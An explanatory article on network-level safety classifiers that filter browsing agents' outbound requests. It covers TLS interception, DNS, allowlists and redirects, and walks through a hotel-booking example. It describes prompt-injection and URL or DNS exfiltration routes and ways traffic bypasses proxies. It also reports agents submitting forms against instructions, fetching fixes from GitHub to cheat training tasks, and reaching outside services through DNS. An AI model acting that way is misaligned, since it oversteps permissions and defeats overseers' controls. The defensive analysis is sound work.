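# Network-level safety classifiers for web-browsing AI agents

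## What is a network-level safety classifier, and what is it meant to stop?

A network-level safety classifier filters the internet traffic of an AI agent. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds its browser and other tools, and it can affect the outside world only by sending messages, called outbound requests, to servers. Every outbound request passes through a checkpoint that the agent does not control, usually a proxy (a server that relays traffic for another machine). At that checkpoint, the classifier allows the request, blocks it, or holds it for review. The classifier can be a few written rules, a trained model, or a mixture of the two.

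Browsing agents are AI systems that carry out a user's task by opening, reading and operating web pages. People use them to compare prices, fill in forms and book travel, sometimes with the agent logged in to their accounts. A wrong request can spend money or give away private data, and nobody can recall it once it has reached the server.

### Why the sandbox needs a way out

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) divides a browsing agent into a client where the user types, a browsing environment that loads pages, and a service that runs the AI model. The model works in a loop. At each step it either stops and reports to the user or issues a tool call, a structured command such as "navigate", "read the page" or "fill this form". The browsing environment carries out the command and returns a description of what happened, which the model reads before choosing its next step. A complicated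 task can take hundreds of tool calls. Text written by strangers enters the system through the results of these calls, which often contain the page itself.

The simplest way to keep an agent from doing damage online would be to cut off its network access, but a browsing agent needs that access to do its task. A coding agent can often work with just the files already on its disk. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, blocks internet access by default while it works, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by Daljeet (2026), who runs a company in this business, in *The frontier labs just made agent egress control official*.

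Saved copies of the web are a partial substitute for live access, and OpenAI now uses them for training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments for the company's most advanced models. The agents practise searching and browsing on a large store of saved pages, as the Israeli news site ynet explained in *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*. That is fine for practice, but a saved copy of a hotel's website does not have tonight's price and cannot take a booking. OpenAI notes that these research settings differ from the ones in which customers use its released models. Even the training infrastructure keeps some outside connections, ynet adds, because OpenAI needs them to run and supervise its experiments. An agent doing a live task needs outside access too, so the practical question is which requests to let out.

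### One request, taken apart

Browsers and servers talk in HTTP, a protocol in which the browser sends a request and the server sends a response. Suppose the agent opens the page for a double room at an invented hotel. The request has these parts:

| Part | In this request | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | `hotel-tejo.example` | Names the site that should receive the request |
| Path | `/rooms/double` | Names the page or file on that site |
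| Query string | `?arrive=14-11&guests=2` | Passes extra values, here the date and the number of guests |
| Method | `GET` | States the kind of operation: GET asks for something, POST hands something over |
| Headers | `User-Agent`, `Cookie` and others | Describe the sender and the formats it accepts, and carry login tokens |
| Body | empty | Holds the data that a POST hands over, such as a completed form |

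The domain, path and query string together make up the address, or URL. A request also has headers, which sometimes identify the sender as an agent. In the traffic captured for *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, a coding agent fetches a test page with an ordinary GET request whose User-Agent header gives the sender as "Claude-User". Cookies, the small tokens by which a site recognises a visitor who has already logged in, matter more. For *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits attacked several browsers with built-in agents and found that current ones automatically attach the user's cookies to requests the agent starts. To a bank or mail provider, such a request looks as though the user had made it.

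A single tool call, such as "navigate", usually causes several requests. The first GET returns a document that refers to other files, such as photographs, fonts, style sheets and scripts, and the browser fetches these without further input from the model. The scripts then send requests of their own, for example to report the visit to an analytics company or to fetch an advertisement. A server may also answer with a redirect, which tells the browser to go to a different address, and the browser normally follows it at once. A classifier at the checkpoint has to judge all of these requests, including many that neither the user nor the model decided to make.

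### Where the harm comes from

Harm can start with the page, the agent or the user, and the classifier would have to detect something different in each case.

Web pages can attack an agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or file to try to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. A language model takes in the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words, and Trail of Bits treat its inability to separate data from instructions as a fundamental limitation. Zhang and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker: someone who controls the whole website, either as its owner or by taking it over, and an ordinary user of a legitimate site who can post a comment or product description there. Because of the second kind, a site's good reputation gives little assurance about the text on any given page. Zhang and colleagues list click fraud, malware downloads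 and the disclosure of private information among the possible outcomes.

Agents can also overstep a task without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups several such cases, including one group in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submission, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as "minimal". They still matter for classifier design because a form sent to the correct website with the correct details has nothing suspicious about its destination.

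Some users also want the agent to do harm. Someone might ask an agent to gather a stranger's home address from a dozen sites, and the agent might do it. Released models usually have classifiers and monitoring to prevent misuse, as Anthropic notes in its account of tests run without them. A network-level filter can add a backstop by blocking certain destinations or file types no matter who asks. But it can't detect this kind of misuse by checking whether requests fit the user's task, because the task itself is harmful and every request will fit it.

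### How fetching an address gives data away

Exfiltration is the sending of private data out of the sandbox to someone who should not have it. A plain GET request is enough to do this. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser must send the server the address of the page it wants to load, and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If an attacker persuades the agent to build and open an address on the attacker's own domain, with the user's email address in the query string, the attacker can read the email address in the log. This works even if the page does not exist or the server returns an error, because the request itself contains the data.

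The user may not notice the leak either. OpenAI points out that the request that leaks the data can be one made in the background to load an embedded image or preview a link, while the agent's reply in the chat mentions nothing private. A safeguard that checks only the agent's replies would therefore miss the leak.

Prompt injection and exfiltration are separate steps, and Trail of Bits describes what an attacker gains from each combination. Injection alone lets the attacker put false information into the agent's answers. If the agent can also make outside requests, the attacker can learn what is in the conversation. If the agent can also read sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can also get the contents of those accounts. Trail of Bits demonstrated all these kinds of attack on working products, which it does not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It considers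 any tool that can send an HTTP request a possible leak, however narrow the tool's official purpose.

The best argument for filtering outbound traffic is that data theft requires sending a request out, and the filter can examine that request whether or not anyone noticed the injection. But when a planted document only leads the agent to tell its user something false, the harm passes from the agent to the user, and there is no odd request for the filter to catch.

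### Neighbouring defences

BrowseSafe, which Zhang and colleagues built, works in the opposite direction, scanning incoming pages for planted instructions before the agent's model sees them. It splits long pages into chunks, checks them in parallel and flags the whole page if any chunk looks malicious. To train and test it, the team generated 14,719 web pages modelled on real ones. They added decoys to harmless pages, such as hidden form fields and code comments, so that a classifier could not succeed by treating every hidden element as an attack.

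On the 3,680 test pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacks (its recall), and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained one (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.904, compared with 0.863 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. BrowseSafe took less than a second per page, while the Sonnet runs took 23 to 36 seconds, too slow for someone waiting on a browser. The competing models date from 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about how current models would compare.

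There are reasons to read the main result cautiously. The developers ran the test themselves, on pages from the same generator that produced the training set, and they concede that most of the other models would do as well or better with the same training. When they tested on attacks placed in parts of the page that had been left out of the training data, F1 fell to 0.788. The false alarm rate is also a little unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a threshold that flags 1% of harmless pages, but their balanced accuracy of 0.912 implies about 1.7%. Even on pages from that generator, the classifier misses about one attack in six. A filter on outbound requests may still block what those attacks make the agent do next.

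Behaviour monitors work closer to the model than a network filter does. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built for its own tests. It recognises attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent evaluations, which can find a problem but not in time to stop it. Other monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and they help to the extent that this text matches what the agent then does. All of these have context that a network filter lacks. A monitor can detect that the agent is about to press a button marked "Reserve", and perhaps why, but it can't inspect what the page's scripts send out in response to the click. The network filter can inspect that message, though without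 knowing which button was pressed or why.

A plain firewall also sits on the network, but it decides which connections to permit, typically by destination and port (the number that marks a type of service on a machine). Newer products for agents use more detailed rules. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which refuses everything that its policy file does not list. A rule in that file can specify the program making the call, the method and the path as well as the host and port. A network-level classifier may well contain rules like these, so the two categories overlap. The difference is that a fixed list stays the same whatever the user asked for. If it allows the path that submits a hotel booking, it will allow a booking even when the user has said not to make one.

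### Three checks and six requests

A network-level classifier for a browsing agent can check a request in three ways. A domain check examines where the request is going. A relevance check tests whether the request fits the user's task. Content-type analysis identifies what kind of data the request sends or fetches, such as a page, image, form or program. Each check can stop a harmless request (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a miss).

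One errand is enough to give all three something to do. A user asks a browsing agent to compare two hotels in Lisbon for a weekend in November and to prepare a booking at the cheaper one without submitting it. In the course of the task, these six requests arrive at the checkpoint:

- (a) A GET for the hotel's own page, with the dates in the query string.
- (b) A GET for a photograph of the room. It goes to a content delivery network, a company whose servers hold copies of files for a great many unrelated websites.
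- (c) A POST to an analytics company, with a body that reports which page is open and what the visitor has done on it.
- (d) A GET to a domain that neither the user nor the agent has mentioned. The agent opened a link marked "guest reviews" on the hotel's page, and the server replied with a redirect to this address, which ends in a query string several hundred characters long.
- (e) A POST to the hotel's server with the contents of the booking form: the user's name, email address and dates.
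- (f) A GET for a PDF file that the hotel's page offers as its booking terms.

The agent's model chose to open the hotel's page and the PDF. The browser sent (b) and (c) because the page's code called for them. In (d), the model picked the link and a redirect set the destination. In (e), the model typed the details into the form, but the request alone does not show whether the model also pressed the button or a script on the page sent the details as the model typed.

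## Where does the check sit, and how much of a request can it read?

How much a classifier can learn about the six requests depends on where it sits. Almost all web traffic now uses HTTPS, which is HTTP encrypted with TLS, so an observer on the network cannot read most parts of a request. A check can either use the few details that remain unencrypted or sit at a point where the text is readable. The usual positions are the name lookup, the connection, the start of the encrypted session, a proxy that decrypts traffic, and a hook inside the browser.

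### Name lookups and connections

Before the browser can open the hotel's page, it needs the server's IP address, the number that routers use to deliver traffic. It gets the address by sending the name `hotel-tejo.example` to a Domain Name System (DNS) server called a resolver. A filter on the resolver can refuse to answer for unwanted domains. This takes little computation, and it could stop request (d), the redirect to a domain nobody had mentioned. But a lookup contains only a name, so it is the same for request (a), which views the room, and request (e), which sends the booking form. The browser also normally keeps the answer for a while, so it may not do another lookup before sending (e).

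The browser then opens a connection to that IP address and a port. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look like a connection to some address on port 443, the standard port for HTTPS. An address also identifies a site less reliably than its name does. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on the Kubernetes container platform, rejects rules based only on IP addresses because the addresses of outside services change. Many unrelated sites may also share a single address, such as that of the content delivery network serving the photograph in (b).

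Address checks are still useful for keeping an agent away from internal systems. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose proxy refuses private network addresses and the addresses where cloud machines fetch their configuration, even if the allowlist permits them. The proxy looks up each hostname itself and connects to the exact address it checked, because the name could otherwise point to one machine during the check and another during the connection.

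A check in the operating system's kernel can also identify the program behind a connection. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a prototype that holds each new connection in the kernel before any packet leaves. The prototype records which process opened the connection and a fingerprint of that process's program file, then waits for a separate verifier's decision. In tests within a single machine, the hold added a median of 4.3 milliseconds per connection. Identifying the program is less useful for a browsing agent, because the program is nearly always the browser.

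### The server name in the TLS handshake

A TLS session begins with a handshake, in which the browser and server agree on encryption keys. The browser's first message normally includes the server's name unencrypted, because one machine may host many sites and has to choose the right certificate to send back. A check at this point can therefore tell the hotel's site from other sites at the same IP address. The path, query string, method, headers and body are encrypted, so in (d) the check can read the unfamiliar domain but not the several hundred characters after it.

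The sender supplies the server name, and the encrypted request may name a different host. Ghosh's proxy requires the server name to match the host the agent asked it to reach, and it refuses a newer kind of handshake that encrypts the name. Without decryption, the proxy cannot compare either name with the one inside the request. Ghosh also acknowledges that the system controls which hosts an agent may contact but does not judge what the agent sends them.

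Browsers also send many requests over one connection. If the checkpoint decides only when the connection opens, a single decision covers both (a) and (e), and it is made while the traffic still looks like ordinary browsing. Gopalakrishna built a test in which a harmless request was followed by an exfiltration request on the same connection. A check that reads only the first data sent would miss the second request. The checkpoint has to read each request to distinguish viewing a room from booking one.

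### How a decrypting proxy works

HTTPS is supposed to stop anyone between the browser and the site from reading the traffic. A decrypting proxy gets round this with the cooperation of whoever runs the sandbox. Browsers verify a site by its certificate, a file that ties a domain name to an encryption key and bears the signature of a certificate authority. Each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, and the sandbox's operator can add to that list. For request (a), the process goes like this:

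1. Before the agent starts, the operator creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's list. The signing key stays at the checkpoint.
2. The browser tells the proxy that it wants to reach `hotel-tejo.example`.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the hotel's server and verifies the genuine certificate.
4. The proxy creates a substitute certificate for `hotel-tejo.example`, signs it with the private authority's key and presents it to the browser. The browser finds the authority on its list and accepts the certificate.
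5. The browser encrypts the request and sends it to the proxy. The proxy decrypts it, and the classifier reads the full address, method, headers and body.
6. If the classifier allows the request, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it over the second connection. The response returns the same way, so the classifier can inspect that too.

This lets the classifier tell (a) from (e), because one is a GET for a page and the other is a POST whose body it can scan for personal details. The classifier still can't be sure what caused the request. A header often names the page that a request came from, but sites can limit what that header contains. Another standard header marks page loads and form submissions that follow a click or similar action, but it doesn't identify the button or link, and browsers leave it off the background requests that scripts send.

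### What decryption costs

The proxy handles passwords, login cookies and the contents of private accounts in readable form. Anyone who breaks into the proxy or any logs it keeps could get all of them. The browser also stops checking sites' real certificates, so a proxy that verifies them poorly makes the agent's connection to every site it visits less secure.

Gopalakrishna proposes a way to read requests without splitting the encrypted session. A probe in the kernel copies outgoing text when a program passes it to its TLS library, just before encryption. The system then holds the encrypted data until a model has scored the text. The session still runs from the program to the real server, and the checkpoint needs no encryption keys. However, the system still reads everything the agent sends, and the probe must match the TLS library the program uses. Gopalakrishna demonstrated the method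 with two builds of OpenSSL, a widely used library, and with Go's built-in TLS library, using a placeholder instead of a real classifier.

Decryption also breaks some software. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the sandboxes used to train the company's Beam model. Engineers had to add their certificate authority to the operating system's list of trusted authorities and to separate lists for individual language runtimes. Applications with their own lists needed further work. Programs with strict certificate pinning, which accept only a particular certificate or key for a given site, could not work with interception. An operator has to give up such programs or let their traffic through unread.

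Decryption probably adds much less delay than waiting for a verdict. In Joos and Pradel's system, each call to the judge model took 3.3 seconds. At that speed, a page that needed 50 files would take nearly three minutes to load if a model judged them one after another.

### Inside the browser

The browser tracks which tab and page each request belongs to, and usually which link or script started it. This information never reaches the network, but a hook in the browser can use it before encryption begins. The hook could connect (d) to the agent's click on "guest reviews", and (b) and (c) to the page's own code. ceLLMate, a research sandbox for browser agents, intercepts requests at this level. The hook, combined with a log of the agent's tool calls, could also help determine whether the agent submitted the form in (e) or a script sent it unprompted.

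A browser hook covers only the browser's traffic and runs inside the sandbox, where a hostile program might disable it. *enclawed* (2026) describes a comparable guard that patches the networking functions inside an AI assistant's own process. For classified work, it also requires the operator to add controls in the kernel. A browser hook likewise makes most sense as a supplement to a checkpoint outside the sandbox.

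The table compares the positions for ordinary HTTPS traffic. "Path" includes the query string.

| Position | Domain | Path | Method | Body | Response | Page or action behind the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Yes | No | No | No | No, only the IP address for the name | No |
| Connection | No, only IP address and port | No | No | No | No, only size and timing | No, at most the program |
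| TLS handshake | Usually | No | No | No | No, only size and timing | No |
| Decrypting proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes the page, and for page loads whether a click came first |
| Browser hook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | The page, and often the link or script |

### Closing the other routes

Even a check that reads requests perfectly is useless if traffic can bypass it. Every attempt to reach a protected resource, here the outside network, must pass through the check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. A common arrangement fails this requirement because it only has a setting that tells programs in the sandbox to use a proxy. As Gopalakrishna notes, a program can ignore the setting or start another program that ignores it. In one of the tests, a direct connection bypassed a conventional proxy running beside the agent, and the kernel-level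 hold caught it.

There are several ways to enforce the rule. Ghosh's sandbox is a small virtual machine that has no network card and can communicate only with a program on the host. *Grimlock* (2026) uses kernel hooks at the sandbox boundary to redirect all traffic to a guard proxy in a separate virtual machine. An operator can also have the kernel refuse all connections except those to the proxy.

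A name lookup sends a message outside the network, and the name it contains can carry data. Lookups are easy to overlook because they seem like mere preparation for a request. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter did not cover. Ghosh's proxy does not look up an unlisted name until both the policy component and a person have approved the connection. If it looked up the name first, the name would already have left the network by the time the connection was refused.

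A checkpoint also has to understand or block traffic that isn't ordinary HTTP. The newest version of HTTP runs over a different transport protocol from older ones, video calls use their own protocols, and a WebSocket begins as an HTTP request but then becomes an open channel for other messages. Blocking the newest version of HTTP does little harm because browsers can usually fall back to an older one, but blocking the call protocols may break a site's calls. Even a decrypting proxy may extract little information from unfamiliar traffic. For raw connections, the proxy in Joos and Pradel's system passes only the host and port to its judge.

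The checkpoint must also be somewhere the agent can't alter. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents that had administrator rights in their sandboxes and could rewrite almost any file there, including system libraries and the tools someone might use to look for tampering. The team therefore trusted nothing inside the sandbox and kept the network rules in a proxy and a network policy that the agents couldn't reach. If an agent deletes the private certificate authority from its own list of trusted authorities, its browser rejects the proxy's certificates and its requests fail.

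A checkpoint can also break down or respond slowly. Gopalakrishna's system resets the connection if no verdict arrives before a deadline, and it ignores late approvals. This approach, called failing closed, blocks some harmless requests when the verifier is slow or down, but an attacker cannot get a connection approved just by stalling the check.

### AgentBouncer: force the route, then judge the request

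AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel built for software engineering agents, combines forced routing with a judgement on each request. Its first layer works on system calls, the operations that a program has the kernel perform. The kernel lets a program connect only to its own machine or to AgentBouncer's proxy.

The proxy, which is the second layer, decrypts each request and passes on the method, address and body. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision in the same run or a matching entry in a fixed list of permissions. If it finds neither, a judge model decides. The judge receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. It assesses whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request even if it seems necessary, and allow a safe one that the task clearly needs. For cases in between, the weaker the need, the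 more certain the judge must be that the request is safe. File operations and program launches go through the same procedure.

For the evaluation, Joos and Pradel took 85 attack goals adapted from an existing benchmark, RedCode-Exec, and delivered each in four ways: an instruction injected into the task, a malicious tool, a script planted in the environment and a poisoned code repository. That gave 340 attacks, each paired with a real bug-fixing task. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, served as both agent and judge. These were the main results:

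| Measure | No defence | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (340 attacks) | 99.41% | 10.59% |
| Tasks solved, no attack present | 71.47% | 72.94% |
| Harmless tool calls with something blocked, no attack present | – | 3.42% |
| Harmless tool calls that failed as a result, no attack present | – | 0.25% |
| Average time per task, no attack present | 60 s | 108 s |

The headline figure covers damage to files and processes as well as network attacks, so it isn't the error rate of a network filter. AgentSentinel, an earlier monitor that could not read addresses or bodies, judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network-based attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer's judge. The two systems differ in other ways, so better visibility may not explain the whole difference, but the result is still good evidence that reading the full request helps.

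In one attack, the malicious code read a configuration file and posted it to a server whose name suggested a telemetry service. The judge usually allowed the code to read the file, which is harmless on its own, but refused the POST every time. A filter limited to the server name would have had to decide based on that plausible name alone.

AgentBouncer could use a slow judge because it rarely called it. An average task involved 28,167 decisions, of which the judge made 7.8. The fixed list handled almost 97%, and stored decisions covered most of the rest. When Joos and Pradel removed the judge and refused everything not on the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks.

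The evaluation used one coding agent and no browser tasks. The attack goals came from a general benchmark, so the results are weak evidence of how the judge would perform against an attacker who designs requests specifically to evade it.

### Network controls in model training

Two recent training reports describe these checks in everyday use. In both cases, the developers worried about agents cheating on their tasks. This is a different problem from theft by an outsider, but it requires much the same tools.

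Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1, a model designed to work in teams of agents, across 147 task environments. Some tasks asked agents to fix a bug in a public software project. After the team removed the published fix from the project's local history, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit went to GitHub for the project's code or the fix itself. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team could not cut off the network because setting up a task often required downloading software.

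Zarov and colleagues' proxy checks the host, path and method of every decrypted request against an ordered list of rules, and refuses anything that no rule allows. It returns an error with the reason, so that the agent's tools fail at once instead of hanging. In audit mode it only logs what it would have refused, which lets the team look for false blocks before enforcing a rule. A sandbox can start with permissive rules for setup and switch to stricter ones before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old rules, because a connection left open could bypass the new ones. The team also found that they had to write rules for each task, since a legitimate site such as a package registry may contain the answer to the exercise.

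Reflection gives each Beam sandbox its own network component, which receives the sandbox's traffic and opens new connections only for what the policy allows. The check uses the destination, the protocol, related DNS information and, where needed, the identity in the TLS session, so it depends mainly on where traffic is going. Allowed traffic then passes to a shared service that stores copies of downloads and logs requests by sandbox. Besides allowing or blocking traffic, the policy can redirect a request for a software package to an internal copy of the registry, so the agent gets its file with less contact with the outside world.

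### What changes for a browser

All these systems mainly serve coding agents, whose network needs are fairly predictable. A coding agent might need a few package registries, a code host and a model provider. A browsing agent may have to visit any site the user names, and each page loads content from other domains that neither the user nor the operator chose. For the Lisbon errand, refusing every domain outside a short list would probably block the room photographs and might block the hotel's website.

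AgentBouncer's savings may not carry over to web browsing either. Most of the operations it handled were routine reads of files that software uses repeatedly, while a new website produces new addresses. Joos and Pradel also let the judge extend an approval for a read-only request to every address that begins the same way. This is riskier on the web, where a GET request can carry private data in its query string.

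Timing is another problem. AgentBouncer judges a request in the context of the current tool call, but a page's scripts can keep sending requests after the "navigate" command has finished. The analytics message in (c) might therefore arrive while the agent is already reading the other hotel's page. A judge that sees only the current tool call as context could easily connect the message to the wrong action. Information from a browser hook would be particularly useful here.

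### How common is network filtering?

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source assistants that run on users' own machines and can browse, send messages and run commands. The researchers divided such agents into four design types and picked the project with the most GitHub stars in each. Only NemoClaw, the NVIDIA system with the detailed policy file, had full network filtering. IronClaw had a partial version, an allowlist of addresses for its tools. OpenClaw and Nanobot had none. The sample is too small to show how common network filtering is across the industry, and it was chosen for popularity and leaves out coding agents. But it shows that widely used agents were running without a network filter in 2026.

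The team also attacked all four systems, using the recommended default settings where possible and allowing each attack up to three attempts. They got the agent to fetch an arbitrary web address on every system except NemoClaw. IronClaw's partial filter did not prevent it. Pirch and colleagues argue that controls must apply equally to browsing, messaging, email, shell commands and add-on programs, because an attacker blocked on one channel can use another.

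NemoClaw did fail a different test when, like the other three, it messaged people it had no permission to contact. Messages on a chat platform normally go to the platform's own servers, whoever the recipient is, so an allowlist that permits the platform permits messages to strangers as well as to approved contacts.

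## What can a domain check establish?

A domain check depends only on where a request is going. In the Lisbon errand, it can distinguish the hotel's site from the unfamiliar one in (d), but it can't distinguish viewing the room in (a) from sending the booking form in (e).

### What counts as the same site

A domain is a name such as `hotel-tejo.example`. Whoever controls it can create subdomains by adding parts on the left, so only the hotel can set up `booking.hotel-tejo.example`. The registrable domain is the portion a customer can buy, which consists of one part the customer chooses plus the ending under which a registry sells names. Some endings contain a dot, as `.co.uk` does, so software can't find the registrable domain by counting dots. Browsers use a shared list of endings, the Public Suffix List.

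An origin is more exact and combines the scheme (`http` or `https`), the full hostname and the port. Browsers use it to stop one site's scripts from reading another site's data, and Chrome's Agent Origin Sets use it to limit what Chrome's own agent can reach. The hotel's main site and its booking subdomain share a registrable domain but are different origins. Neither unit includes the path.

Suppose an allowlist contains the entry `hotel-tejo.example`, and the agent asks for these two addresses:

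- `https://booking.hotel-tejo.example/rooms`
- `https://cheap-hotel-tejo.example/rooms`

The hotel controls the first. Anyone could have registered the second. The result depends on how the check compares names:

| Matching rule | `booking.hotel-tejo.example` | `cheap-hotel-tejo.example` |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hostname must be identical | Refuse | Refuse |
| The hostname must end with the same text | Allow | Allow |
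| The hostname must be identical, or end with a dot followed by the entry | Allow | Refuse |

Exact matching wrongly blocks the legitimate address, and matching by ending wrongly admits the unrelated one. The last rule gets both right, but it fails with companies that give subdomains to their customers. If a hosting company gives every customer a subdomain of `pages-host.example`, one entry for the company admits every customer's site.

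Products differ in whether an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that Claude models use to retrieve web pages. An entry in that tool's list automatically covers all subdomains and may include a path. In the fetch tool for Docker's own agent, an entry such as `docker.com` covers the domain and its subdomains, while an entry that begins with a dot covers only the subdomains. An operator who copies an allowlist from a product with exact matching into either tool will therefore permit subdomains that the original product did not.

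Anthropic also warns about domain names that look identical to genuine ones but use letters from another script, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. The DNS encodes such a name differently, so a checkpoint that compares encoded names can distinguish the two. An allowlist with the genuine name will then block the imitation. A blocklist will block it only if someone has already listed it, and a person approving the name by eye may not notice the difference.

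### Lists, categories and scores

A domain check needs some source of information about which sites are acceptable. The four common forms treat an unknown domain very differently:

| Form | Where its data come from | A domain it has never met | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The operator, the product's maker or the author of a task | Refuse | Blocks harmless sites; keeps entries that are outdated or too broad |
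| Blocklist | Abuse reports and scans of the web | Allow | Misses new hostile domains |
| Category database | Crawlers and classifiers, often those of a specialist vendor | Label "unclassified"; the operator decides what follows | Mislabels sites that are mixed or have changed |
| Reputation score | Registration date, abuse records, similarity to familiar names | Give a poor or neutral score; a threshold decides | Penalises honest newcomers; trusts old domains under new control |

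Allowlists give the strongest protection against an attacker who collects data on their own domain. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the titles, descriptions and snippets that software uses to build link previews. Across 480 runs, an agent based on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, sent out private data with a probability of about 0.89, even though its reply to the user could look harmless. That rate is a poor guide to agents with stronger models. But an allowlist without the attacker's domain would have blocked the requests however often the model followed the planted instructions.

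Strict lists also block safe sites. OpenAI argues that they suit the web badly because people visit far more than a handful of popular sites, and that people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them without thinking. A list can also go out of date. Simon Willison, a software developer who documents attacks on AI agents, describes a 2025 case in which Salesforce restricted the domains from which its Agentforce product could load images. One allowed domain had presumably been safe when it was added, but its registration had since expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and showed that customer data could reach their server. Salesforce then audited the list and added a separate control on the links its agent could generate.

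Blocklists cause fewer false blocks, but they can only block hostile sites that somebody has already found. Google checks links in its Gemini assistant with a system based on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites. Cisco's *Block webhook.site exfil* provides a blocklist made for agents, which covers known sites that record whatever anyone sends them and similar collection points. Cisco also warns about webhooks, addresses that accept automated messages, in ordinary Discord and Slack workspaces. A domain rule can't block a hostile webhook there without blocking the rest of the service.

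Category databases sort sites into groups such as gambling, file sharing or artificial intelligence. According to *Web Category Filtering*, a post by an engineer who works on Microsoft Defender, companies that already crawl the web for a search engine can classify sites themselves, but most filter makers buy the data from a vendor. The labels are a matter of judgement, and a site's content can change at any time. Two Microsoft products get most of their data from the same vendor, yet one labels Google's Gemini site as artificial intelligence and the other leaves it unclassified.

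New sites are a particular problem because nobody announces a domain when it goes online, and the database has no label for a site until the vendor finds it. Vendors look for new domains in public certificate logs, links on pages they crawl, DNS lookup records and browser reports. An operator could block every unclassified site, but that would also block a company's internal sites, which an outside vendor can never visit.

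Categories are even harder to apply to the files that a page loads in the background. In one case from the same post, a company blocked generative AI sites to keep its data from unapproved vendors. Employees then got block notices on the benefits website that their HR department had told them to use, because its help chatbot came from a firm that had recently moved into generative AI. Checking only the page's own address would have avoided that false block, but it would also have let a harmless-looking page embed anything from a forbidden site. Leaving background files unchecked is unsafe for a browsing agent, since a single image request can leak data.

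A filter that protects a person from unwanted content can look up the domain's category while the page is loading and then withhold the page. A filter that stops an agent from exfiltrating data must finish the lookup before it sends anything, because the outgoing request may itself contain the stolen data.

Reputation scores combine weaker signals, such as a domain's age and its similarity to another name. Age is useful because attackers often use new domains. The Microsoft engineer notes that blocking uncategorised sites less than, say, 30 days old gives some protection against targeted phishing. Edit distance measures similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. `hotel-teio.example` is one change away from the hotel's real name, which is suspicious if the user asked for the real one. But short, legitimate names are often one change apart too,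 and a small hotel may well have launched its website last month. A long-established site that an attacker has just taken over would score well on both tests.

### Name, address and server

The domain name the check approves, the IP address behind it and the server that answers must all match. Otherwise, the actual request differs from the one the check approved.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents that try to cheat. Each task has a list of domains the agent may reach, such as a package repository, and SplitBench blocks all other outside traffic except calls to the AI model. Like Ghosh's proxy, SplitBench's proxy refuses a permitted domain if it resolves to an internal address. Otherwise, whoever controls that domain's DNS records could direct the agent to a machine on the operator's private network.

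Like Ghosh's proxy, SplitBench's requires the server name in the TLS handshake to match, and it cannot see the host named inside the encrypted request. Even if all the names match, that shows only that the request went to the named site. It is no evidence that the site is honest, because a certificate only confirms control of the name.

### Every hop of a redirect

One redirect can lead to another, so a single link may take the browser through several servers. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. OpenAI gives this as one reason why a list of trusted sites is not enough. If the check covered only the address the agent opened, it would approve (d) because the link began at the hotel.

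Each hop in a redirect chain reaches a network checkpoint as a separate request, so a classifier that judges every request will cover redirects without special treatment. Later hops can go unchecked if the classifier judges only the address in the agent's "navigate" command, or if one approval covers everything that follows. By the time the classifier refuses a later hop, the earlier servers have already received their requests, but refusing (d) would still keep its long query string from the unfamiliar site.

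Redirects can also carry login credentials to the wrong host. Docker lets operators attach headers to an agent's requests, including ones that contain credentials. Its fetch tool removes all attached headers when a redirect leads to a different host, but Docker still recommends an allowlist as the strongest protection against accidental leaks.

Some forwarding never appears as a redirect. A remote proxy is a website that fetches pages from other sites and returns them under its own name, so the checkpoint can check only the proxy's domain. Category filters therefore often block remote proxies as a group. The resulting labels can be odd. Microsoft Defender's filter, for example, lists archive.org, the Internet Archive's site, under "Illegal Software" because Microsoft put its vendor's category for remote proxies there.

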